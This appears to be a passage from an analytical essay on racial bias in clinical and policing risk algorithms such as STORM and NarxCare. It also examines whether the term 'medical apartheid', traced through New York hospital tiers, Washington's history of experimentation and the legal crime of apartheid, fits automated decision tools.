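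Researchers have compared outcomes by race for a different tool, STORM, which the Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the risk of an overdose or suicide-related event. The Incidental Economist's *VHA's Risk Prediction Model* describes a 2023 study of 84,473 veterans with high scores. Over the next six months, Black veterans were less likely to have a recorded overdose or similar event than white veterans with similar scores. STORM therefore seems to overstate Black veterans' risk relative to white veterans', although it does not use race. The true difference may be larger, because white veterans more often get care outside the agency, which may not learn of their overdoses.

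It is not clear that this error hurts Black veterans. A high STORM score can lead to a case review that offers safer treatment, which would give them extra help. But if doctors responded to high scores by cutting off medication, Black veterans would suffer more of the harm. The study did not examine what doctors did.

Outsiders have struggled to check NarxCare's accuracy. Bamboo Health reported a precision of 0.75, meaning that 75% of the people the model flagged had the outcome. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the model from its published description and tested it on two other sets of records, where its precision was between 0.01 and 0.32. They had to predict different outcomes, such as starting treatment for opioid addiction, so their results do not prove the company's figure wrong, but they do show that outsiders cannot verify it from the published description alone. Bamboo Health says it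 gives its clients the inputs and their weights. A 2025 review, *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, found that the clinical impact of such tools was still unclear.

Patients have less information than researchers do. They cannot open NarxCare, though they can request their prescription records from the state and ask it to correct mistakes. Corrections do not help a cancer patient whose records are accurate but misleading. The company tells doctors not to refuse medication solely because of its scores, but a patient may never learn how much a score influenced the decision. *Automated opioid risk scores* treats this as epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as sources of knowledge, for example by discounting what they say about their own pain.

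Wang and colleagues write that NarxCare has avoided premarket review, although FDA guidance counts software that produces a risk score for a disease as a medical device. Pendo and Oliva (2024) suggest challenging NarxCare's scores as disability discrimination. Since chronic pain and addiction can be disabilities, a patient could make this claim without proving any racial effect.

The opioid case is therefore good evidence that people have little power to contest these systems, but much weaker evidence that the systems reproduce anti-Black inequality, because nobody outside the company has been able to measure this.

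### Striking cases and null results

The claim that the same harm recurs everywhere is vulnerable to selection bias, because researchers and journalists look for biased tools and publicise the worst examples. Suppose 200 tools all have racial errors, and each error is equally likely to favour or disadvantage Black people. About 100 of the tools will disadvantage Black people, and readers of a book about the worst 20 of those will see what looks like a consistent pattern.

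A weakness of Achiume's report is that it collects examples of discrimination from many countries without estimating how common they are. She acknowledges that nobody can know how Prometea, software that suggests rulings to judges in Argentina, has affected racial minorities. But she still writes that such systems carry a high risk of making existing disparities worse.

Defenders of the structural argument can reply that the known cases share causes. A shared cause that researchers have tested is much better evidence for their argument than a long list of separate cases. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used health scores by how well they predicted spending. If spending understates Black patients' illness, any similar bias in several of those scores would have a common cause. The manufacturer of one score found the same pattern nationwide.

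Null and reversed results are harder to explain. The recent audit of pain treatment found no significant racial differences, and some triage models gave Black patients higher priority. In simulations of Baltimore, PredPol's software moved patrols towards white neighbourhoods in most of the settings that included all crimes. In Los Angeles, the racial make-up of arrests was about the same whether software or human analysts chose where to patrol.

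Some of these results are compatible with the structural argument. The pain and triage tests could not detect inequality in the records themselves. Under Mayson's theory, software and human analysts in Los Angeles would also produce similar results if both relied on the same biased history. But if a racial gap confirms the theory, and the absence of a gap only means that researchers looked in the wrong place, no study could count against it.

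### Poverty as an explanation

Black Americans are poorer on average than white Americans, so some apparent effects of race may be effects of poverty. The payment gap between hospitals shrank when researchers took insurance into account. Scores that penalise missed appointments or unstable care can also harm poor white people.

Adjusting for poverty can also hide part of the racial gap that researchers want to measure. Suppose a clinic treats pain in 80% of insured patients and 50% of uninsured ones, whatever their race, and 90% of its white patients but only 60% of its Black patients have insurance. The clinic treats 77% of the white patients and 68% of the Black patients. An analyst who compares only patients with the same insurance status will find no racial gap, even though the treatment rate is nine percentage points lower for Black patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing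 of Pain Medication*, a study of American primary care, warns that adjusting for insurance could understate disparities in this way.

Whether this gap is an example of structural racism depends on why fewer Black patients are insured. If employers' discrimination kept them out of jobs with health insurance, the clinic's rule extends the effects of that discrimination to medical care, even though the rule applies equally to patients of every race. The best remedy might still be race-neutral. Insuring everyone would close the gap and also help the uninsured white patients.

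Poverty does not seem to fully explain racial gaps in avoidable hospital stays. In *Segregated Patterns of Hospital Care Delivery and Health Outcomes*, Lin, Hammond and colleagues (2023) studied 280 American hospital regions and found wider gaps where Black patients were more likely to share a hospital mainly with other Black patients. For chronic conditions, a one-standard-deviation increase in this isolation was associated with a gap wider by 481 stays per 100,000 people, or 277 after they adjusted for poverty, income, insurance and other factors.

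These results come from a single year and do not prove that isolation caused the gaps. They also depend on how researchers measure segregation. A second measure, the share of patients who would have to change hospitals to make the racial mix the same at every hospital, was not significantly related to the gaps.

### Whether repairs are enough

The main objection to the structural argument is that people have already fixed some of these systems. In tests, changing what the cost-based score was trained to predict removed most of its bias, without any wider change in society. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on that study, argued in a 2019 New York Times article that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Years earlier, he had helped run an experiment that sent employers thousands of invented résumés to show that they discriminated against applicants with Black-sounding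 names. Finding the bias in the health score took only a statistical analysis of existing records, and its maker could change the software, but there is no comparable way to change how thousands of hiring managers make decisions.

Mullainathan had developed the legal side of this argument with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A biased manager can hide his reasons or not know them, but an algorithm's designers have to specify which outcome it predicts, which inputs it may use and how it learns. An investigator with access can therefore examine each choice and test alternatives. The four writers stress that this works only if someone requires companies to keep the data and let investigators see it. They also accept that a disparity can remain after designers correct their own choices, and attribute the remainder to a group's structural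 disadvantages.

*Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* describes how the veterans' health service began building a framework in 2019 for this kind of check on STORM, to test whether its score performed differently by race, sex and age. The agency runs the tool, treats the patients and records what happens to them, so its researchers could compare outcomes for patients with the same score. With NarxCare, the company controls the model, the states control the records, and patients' later health may be recorded somewhere else.

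Repairing a tool also depends on having something better to measure, which is harder to find for crime than for illness. A repair may change little if staff hardly use the tool, as New York hospitals found with the calculator for births after a caesarean.

Much of the dispute comes from the word "harm" in the fifth step of the argument. The claim that repairs cannot end the harm is false if "harm" means the bias of a particular score, as the cost-based score shows, but true if it means the unequal care, policing and income that shape the records, which a new label does not change. Those inequalities are no reason to delay repairing a score, since the repair could give sick people a nurse in the meantime. The structural argument is most convincing as a warning that new tools will keep reproducing the problem as long as the institutions that supply their data remain unequal.

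### Evidence that would count against the argument

The structural argument makes predictions that researchers could test. Any of the following findings would weaken it:

- In a random sample of the tools now in use, errors favour Black people about as often as they disadvantage them.
- Tools trained on records from places with little segregation or unequal policing have racial gaps just as large as those trained on records from places with a lot.
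- After a health system changes a biased label, equally ill Black and white patients go on receiving equal care for years, and the system's new tools do not bring the gap back.
- People whom a system has wrongly scored usually get the mistake corrected without help from a lawyer, a journalist or a researcher.

If the gaps were large for tools trained on some kinds of records, such as spending and drug arrests, but small for tools trained on others, such as laboratory results, the problem would lie in the first kind of record and not in prediction itself, contrary to Mayson's view.

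Nobody seems to have drawn the random sample, partly because neither police forces nor hospitals publish complete lists of their tools. Researchers would also need to know the race of the people these tools score. Achiume urges governments to collect and publish such data, and notes that some European Union countries prohibit collecting it, which would rule out most of these tests there.

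## The meanings of "medical apartheid" and whether it fits automated decisions

"Medical apartheid" is a more serious charge than structural racism, because apartheid was South Africa's system of racial rule and is now an international crime. No treaty defines "medical apartheid", and writers have used the term for hospitals that sort patients into separate tiers, abusive experiments on Black Americans, health care in apartheid South Africa, and Israel's treatment of Palestinian patients. Some automated tools share features with the separate tiers or the experiments, but no known case meets the legal definition of apartheid.

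### From segregated hospitals to separate clinics

American hospitals used to separate patients by race openly, and the Hill-Burton Act of 1946 let them build "separate but equal" facilities with federal money. *Conditions of Participation* (Sanford, 2023) describes how George Simkins, a Black dentist in Greensboro, North Carolina, and several doctors and patients sued two hospitals in 1962. A federal appeals court ruled in their favour the following year and struck down the "separate but equal" provision.

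Formal segregation ended in most other hospitals because they needed Medicare money. The programme was due to start in July 1966, and the government refused to pay hospitals that segregated patients. When inspectors visited, some hospitals hid segregation signs under pictures or posed fake patients in mixed wards. By the launch, officials judged that more than 90% of the country's hospitals and more than 70% of those in the South were complying.

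Forty years later, Bronx Health REACH, a coalition of community and religious groups, argued that New York's hospitals still separated patients by race, but did it through insurance. *Separate and Unequal*, a 2005 report for the coalition by Calman, Ruddock and colleagues, called this "medical apartheid". About 52% of Black New Yorkers and 63% of Latinos had public insurance or none, compared with 24% of white New Yorkers. A hospital that separated patients by insurance would therefore separate many of them by race.

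At Bellevue, a public hospital in Manhattan, 67% of discharges were of uninsured or publicly insured patients, compared with less than 9% at New York University's private hospital one block away. *Separate and Unequal Care in New York City* (Calman, Golub and colleagues, 2006) gives another example from Queens, where the figures were over 75% at a public hospital and 15% at a private one four blocks away. Location cannot explain such large differences between neighbouring hospitals.

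Some private hospitals also ran two outpatient systems. Privately insured patients went to "faculty practices", where each patient had a fully trained specialist and could reach a doctor at night. Patients with Medicaid or no insurance usually went to clinics, where they saw doctors in training who rotated through the department. Outside office hours, the clinics sent patients to the emergency room.

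Hospitals had a financial reason to keep the two systems apart. Medicaid paid them more for a clinic visit than for a visit to a faculty practice, even when both used the same rooms on different days. The coalition wanted the state to pay the clinic rate for both kinds of visit. It expected the change to add no cost, because almost all Medicaid patients were already going to the clinics.

### How separate the tiers were

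Sorting patients by insurance separates Black and white patients less completely than sorting them by race. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 Black and 1,000 white New Yorkers with the insurance rates in the report, and sends everyone without private insurance to its clinic. The clinic would get 520 Black and 240 white patients, and the faculty practice would get 480 Black and 760 white patients.

Researchers often measure separation with the dissimilarity index, which for this hospital is

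D = ½ × Σ |bᵢ/B − wᵢ/W|

where bᵢ and wᵢ are the numbers of Black and white patients in each part of the hospital, and B and W are the totals. The result is ½ × (|0.52 − 0.24| + |0.48 − 0.76|), or 28%. It would be 0% if the clinic and the faculty practice had the same racial mix, and 100% if no Black patient shared either of them with a white patient.

Liu, Ornstein and colleagues (2022), in *Use of hospitals in the New York City Metropolitan Region, by race*, used 2010 data to calculate the index for Medicare patients at 84 hospitals. The index comparing Black patients with everyone else was 36.1% for the whole region, while the median was 23.5% within counties and 13.4% within local hospital areas. Much of the separation therefore seems to result from where people live, although many local areas have only a few hospitals among which patients could be divided.

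Hospitals with a higher share of Black patients tended to have lower government quality ratings, with a correlation of −0.57, but they did not tend to have fewer essential services or less equipment. The ratings came from 2021, 11 years after the patient data, so the comparison is approximate.

### The 2008 civil rights complaint

*A Community Mobilizes to End Medical Apartheid* (Golub, Calman and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Bronx coalition used 200 recorded phone calls to test whether five major hospitals sorted patients by insurance. Callers asked about specialists, following a script and changing only the insurance of the relative who supposedly needed an appointment. The hospitals referred privately insured patients to faculty practices and Medicaid patients to clinics.

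The calls were similar to a counterfactual audit, except that the callers varied insurance instead of race. They are good evidence that hospitals sorted patients by insurance, but they could not show whether staff treated Black and white patients with the same insurance differently.

In June 2008, the coalition's lawyers filed a complaint with New York's attorney general against Montefiore, Mount Sinai and New York-Presbyterian hospitals. They argued that the hospitals had broken the Hill-Burton Act and state rules by discriminating against Medicaid patients. They also alleged racial discrimination under Title VI and New York City's human rights law, because the sorting disproportionately affected people of colour, even if nobody intended it. The federal government has since repealed most of the Title VI rules on disproportionate effects.

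According to Golub and colleagues, nobody in the earlier meetings with hospitals and officials had denied that the two systems existed. Hospital representatives said combining them was impractical and would make it harder to attract leading specialists and private patients. After the complaint, a spokesperson told CNN that the clinics provided care for the poor "where it otherwise would not exist". The attorney general took no remedial action, and a state bill to require integrated care did not get a hearing in 2010.

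The evidence that hospitals separated patients is stronger than the evidence that the clinics gave worse treatment. Golub and colleagues cite studies in which doctors in training did not lower the quality of primary care, and they found no research on specialty clinics. They rely instead on studies linking regular contact with the same doctor to earlier diagnosis and fewer hospital stays. The 2005 report adds that Black cancer patients reached a five-year survival rate of 54% in 1996, 12 years after white patients did. That delay suggests the gap is not genetic but does not show that two-tier hospitals caused it.

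### Washington's history of medical experiments

The best-known use of the term is the title of Harriet Washington's *Medical Apartheid* (2006), a history of experiments on Black Americans from the colonial period onwards. It describes how the nineteenth-century surgeon James Marion Sims developed an operation for a childbirth injury by practising on enslaved women without anaesthesia. It also covers the Tuskegee study (1932–1972), in which US government doctors observed untreated syphilis in nearly 400 Black men without telling them the study's purpose, and continued long after a cure became available.

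Washington argues that Tuskegee was part of a pattern lasting centuries. Treating it as a single scandal, she writes, makes Black patients' distrust of medicine look like an overreaction. The pattern is harder to establish in some of the later cases, because researchers also experimented on white prisoners and patients. In those cases, Washington claims, researchers chose Black people disproportionately and used them more often in the dangerous experiments.

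The book won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction. Denise Grady, reviewing it for The New York Times, called it important but found some of its arguments less convincing than others.

Washington uses the term differently from the Bronx report. In her sense, the separation is that Black and white patients are subject to different standards of consent and acceptable risk. A hospital could treat both groups in the same ward and still commit the abuses she describes, by asking white patients for consent and experimenting on Black patients without it.

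### Health care under South African apartheid

In South Africa, the term refers to health care under a government that enforced racial separation by law from 1948 to 1994. In *Apartheid Medicine*, Nightingale, Hannibal and colleagues (1990) blamed racism for the country's unequal health funding. Hospitals for Black patients were ill-equipped and overcrowded, while hospitals for white patients had room to spare. Their article appeared in JAMA, an American medical journal, which published "Medical apartheid: an American perspective" the following year.

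*The Formation and Transformation of Medical Apartheid in Palestine* (Tanous, Asi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1981 conference in Brazzaville that blamed Black South Africans' poor health on their lack of land, decent housing, education and political power, as well as on separate hospitals. The conference concluded that South Africa could not build a health system for everyone without first dismantling apartheid. By contrast, American transplant authorities replaced a biased kidney formula while leaving the rest of the health system much as it was.

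### Barhoush and Amon's definition

The public health researchers Yazid Barhoush and Joseph Amon proposed a formal definition in a 2023 article accusing Israel of medical apartheid in the occupied Palestinian territories. As Tanous and colleagues quote it, medical apartheid is a discriminatory system "seeking to reinforce racial or ethnic segregation" that causes direct harm and stark inequality in health care. Barhoush and Amon based their accusation on underinvestment in Palestinian health care, Israeli attacks on health facilities and workers, and delays or refusals of permits for Palestinians to travel for treatment.

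The Israeli government rejects the charge of apartheid. In *Dissecting the Anti-Israel 'Medical Apartheid' Myth*, Van Koningsveld (2023) replies that the Palestinian Authority has been responsible for health care since 1994 and that about 100,000 Palestinians a year receive permits to enter Israel for treatment. He also cites a large rise in Palestinian life expectancy after 1967. He writes for HonestReporting, which campaigns against what it considers anti-Israel bias in the media. Barhoush and Amon hold Israel primarily responsible because it is the occupying power.

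The two sides are partly answering different questions. Life expectancy can rise while access to care is unequal, and unequal access alone does not prove an intention to keep one group in power.

Tanous and colleagues, who support the charge, write that in 2024 the International Court of Justice found Israel in breach of the ban on racial segregation and apartheid. The treaty article bans both, and the court did not specify which it had found.

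### Apartheid as a crime

International law defines apartheid but not medical apartheid. The United Nations' *International Convention on the Suppression and Punishment of the Crime of Apartheid*, adopted in 1973, declares apartheid a crime against humanity. The encyclopedia entry *Convention on Apartheid* lists murder, torture, arbitrary arrest and exploitation among the acts it covers. These acts count as apartheid only if their purpose is to establish and maintain one racial group's domination over another.

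The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty behind the International Criminal Court, has a similar definition, which is reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Apartheid*. It has three main elements:

- Someone commits inhumane acts similar in character to other crimes against humanity.
- The acts take place within an institutionalised regime in which one racial group systematically oppresses and dominates another.
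- The person who commits them intends to maintain that regime.

The acts must also form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and the person committing them must know about the attack. Even a severe racial disparity is not enough without the other elements.

Prosecutors have rarely charged anyone with the crime of apartheid. According to the 2015 article *The Crime against Humanity of Apartheid in a Post-Apartheid World*, nobody had ever been prosecuted for it. South African prosecutors have since added the charge to a case over the 1982 killing of student activists.

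### Three hospital tools compared with each meaning

No scholarly work seems to apply the term "medical apartheid" to automated decisions. The table compares each meaning with three examples: the health score that predicted spending, the kidney formula with a multiplier for Black patients, and AI that hospitals use without telling patients.

| Meaning | Cost-based health score | Old kidney formula | Undisclosed hospital AI |
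|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tiers of care | Partial fit: equally ill Black patients were less likely to get extra care | Partial fit: the waiting list was shared, but the formula differed by race | Fits only if hospitals use it mainly on patients in a lower tier |
| Abusive experimentation | Poor fit | Poor fit | Partial fit if the tool is unproven and hospitals try it mainly on Black patients |
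| Health care under apartheid rule | Does not fit | Shares official racial classification, but not the regime | Does not fit |
| System seeking to reinforce segregation | No evidence of this aim | No evidence of this aim | No evidence of this aim |
| Crime of apartheid | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |

The cost-based score worked somewhat like the sorting in New York, where hospitals used insurance to decide which outpatient system a patient entered. The score used predicted spending to decide who got a nurse. Neither rule included race, but both put Black patients at a disadvantage.

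But the score selected a larger share of Black patients than of white patients, though still too few given how ill they were. It did not divide patients into a white tier and a Black tier, so "medical apartheid" could mislead readers into thinking that the programme mostly excluded Black patients.

The kidney formula comes closer to apartheid in one respect, because it explicitly classified people by race. It used the same multiplier for Black patients whether they had good private insurance or Medicaid. The formula applied a separate standard to Black patients but did not create a separate system of care, since Black and white patients joined the same waiting list and could use the same hospitals.

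The formula also fails the legal test of intent. Its developers wanted more accurate estimates, and the transplant authorities later restored the waiting time that Black patients had lost, which is hard to reconcile with an intent to maintain racial domination. Making someone wait longer for a transplant can be fatal, but a prosecutor would also have to prove that the delay was an inhumane act within a regime of racial oppression.

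Undisclosed AI has more in common with the experiments in Washington's book. A Minnesota health system used an AI model to help plan discharges, and few if any of the patients knew about it. A hospital that uses an unproven tool on patients to find out whether it works is in effect experimenting on them. Routinely using a tested tool without telling patients may still be wrong, but not because it is an experiment.

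Washington's account of contraceptives suggests a closer parallel. She argues that clinics in mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods were among the first to offer newly approved contraceptives widely. Because serious side effects often emerge only once large numbers of people take a drug, she considers the women who used them unwitting participants in a final stage of testing. A hospital would do something similar if it tried a new AI system in its Medicaid clinic for a year before offering it to private patients. Nobody seems to have published evidence that hospitals do this.

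### Whether policing can be "medical"

Face recognition and crime forecasts are not part of health care, so no meaning of "medical apartheid" covers them. The term could apply where medicine and policing overlap, as in state prescription databases. If police access to these records led doctors to treat Black patients' pain less often, the harm would be medical even though policing was part of the cause.

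The legal definition of apartheid covers police conduct more readily than a health score, because the 1973 convention includes arbitrary arrest and illegal imprisonment among its listed acts. But the wrongful arrests that followed false face recognition matches do not meet the rest of the definition. Some of the people arrested were white, and there is no evidence that police made these arrests to maintain racial domination.

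Using "medical apartheid" for both medicine and policing would also hide differences that matter to the people harmed. A patient ranked too low by a risk score may need developers to change what the model is trained to predict, while someone arrested after a false match needs police to check his alibi. A broader term such as "structural racism" can cover both without suggesting that the second problem is medical.

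### The case for the term

The best argument for the term "medical apartheid" is that it draws attention to separation, which the word "bias" can hide. The problem in the Bronx case was a rule that sent Medicaid patients to the clinic. The staff who answered the coalition's calls followed that rule correctly and made no errors against Black patients.

An accurate AI system could contribute to the same problem. Suppose a hospital gives its clinic patients a chatbot to call at night, while faculty practice patients can still speak to a doctor. The chatbot advises Black and white callers equally well, but doctors give better advice. At the insurance rates in the 2005 report, the hospital would direct 52% of its Black patients and 24% of its white patients to the chatbot. An audit of the chatbot's answers would find no racial bias, even though the hospital was giving a larger share of its Black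 patients the worse service.

"Segregation" could also describe New York's system, but Calman and colleagues wanted a stronger word because they believed that the system had "the same deadly effect as apartheid in other settings". The term also connected outpatient billing, a dry subject, to the history of racial separation. The campaign is weak evidence that the word itself achieved much. The coalition grew from 40 groups in 2005 to more than 70 by 2011, and 4,200 people signed its complaint, but other work, including health education, also attracted members, and neither the complaint nor the bill changed the law.

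### The case against it

One objection is that the term blurs the meaning of apartheid, which is a crime. If an inaccurate health score counts as apartheid, the same word describes both a faulty product and a government that classifies its people by race and uses force to keep one group in power.

The term also implies intent, which is missing from most known cases. Hospital managers or developers who hear it may defend their motives instead of examining their data. The people who repaired the cost-based score changed its label without first having to settle whether anyone had meant to harm Black patients.

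"Apartheid" may also lead readers to think that only a new political system will help, as the Brazzaville conference concluded about South Africa. That would be a bad reason to delay replacing a label or a kidney equation. But the term need not have this effect, since one of the Bronx report's main recommendations was a small change to payment rates.

James Forman Jr., a law professor at Yale, made related criticisms of another historical analogy. In *The New Jim Crow* (2010), the lawyer Michelle Alexander compared mass imprisonment to the Jim Crow segregation laws. In *Racial Critiques of Mass Incarceration* (2012), Forman accepts that the analogy exposes how a conviction can shut people out of jobs, voting and public benefits, but he argues that it distorts the causes of mass imprisonment. He says it overemphasises drug offences, although many more state prisoners were serving sentences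 for violent crimes. He also says it overlooks support for tougher punishment among some Black citizens and leaders, who wanted protection from crime, and largely leaves out white and Latino prisoners.

Forman's point about class applies especially to the Bronx report. The old segregation laws applied to Black people regardless of income or education, whereas the risk of imprisonment is much higher for poorly educated Black men than for Black college graduates. Sorting by insurance also divides Black people by class. In the hospital example, 480 of the 1,000 Black patients used the faculty practice, and 240 white patients had to use the clinic. The word "apartheid" leaves out both groups. A campaign for equal care might lose the support of the white clinic patients if it described the problem only as racial.

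The same objection is weaker against the kidney formula, whose multiplier applied to all Black patients, rich or poor. Pulse oximeters can also give misleading readings for dark-skinned patients whatever their income. A word that emphasises race describes these tools more accurately than one that emphasises poverty, though "race correction" and "sensor error" identify the faults more precisely than "apartheid" does.

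Forman also worries that the analogy diminishes the harm of the original Jim Crow laws, and the comparison with apartheid carries a similar risk. A Black patient in New York with private insurance could book an appointment at a faculty practice, while the apartheid laws applied to Black South Africans regardless of their insurance.

### "Digital apartheid" and "digital redlining"

Writers on technology have used "apartheid" more freely, without the word "medical". Warganegara, in *Shifting from 'AI Solutions' to 'AI Coloniality'*, uses "digital apartheid" for a system in which American technology companies collect data from Africans but keep the profits and control in the United States. He argues that surveillance based on such data reinforces racial segregation. His evidence comes mostly from companies' campaigns and other people's research, and he does not measure whether any system separates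 people by race. He is mainly concerned with who owns and profits from the technology, which is a different problem from a hospital score that ranks Black patients too low.

The comparison to apartheid has a more direct historical basis in South Africa than in the United States, where it is only an analogy. A 2021 opinion piece in Daily Maverick discusses Sizwe Mpofu-Walsh's book *The New Apartheid*, which argues that apartheid "did not die, but it was privatised". The writer of the piece grew up in Venda, one of the territories that the apartheid government declared independent to exclude Black people from South African citizenship. He cites face recognition that discriminates against people of African descent as one way technology carries apartheid into a new form. Because apartheid was the law in South Africa within living memory, the term can describe a claim about continuity that researchers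 could test there, for example by checking whether a lender's model still scores people lower in formerly Black areas.

"Digital redlining" refers to American history instead. From the 1930s, government agencies and lenders marked many Black neighbourhoods in red on maps as bad risks for mortgages. Digital redlining usually means using location or online data to give some communities worse services, such as slower internet connections or fewer offers of credit. In 2019, the US housing department accused Facebook of discrimination partly because its map tool let advertisers hide housing advertisements from people in a chosen area.

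This term is narrower than "medical apartheid" and does not imply a crime against humanity. It is also more useful to an investigator, because it suggests looking for a place that stands in for race. Ruha Benjamin's "New Jim Code" covers more systems but gives less guidance on where the fault lies. "Redlining" would reasonably describe a clinic that used ZIP codes to decide who got the worst appointments. It fits the cost-based score less well, because the score relied on patients' past medical claims, not their addresses.
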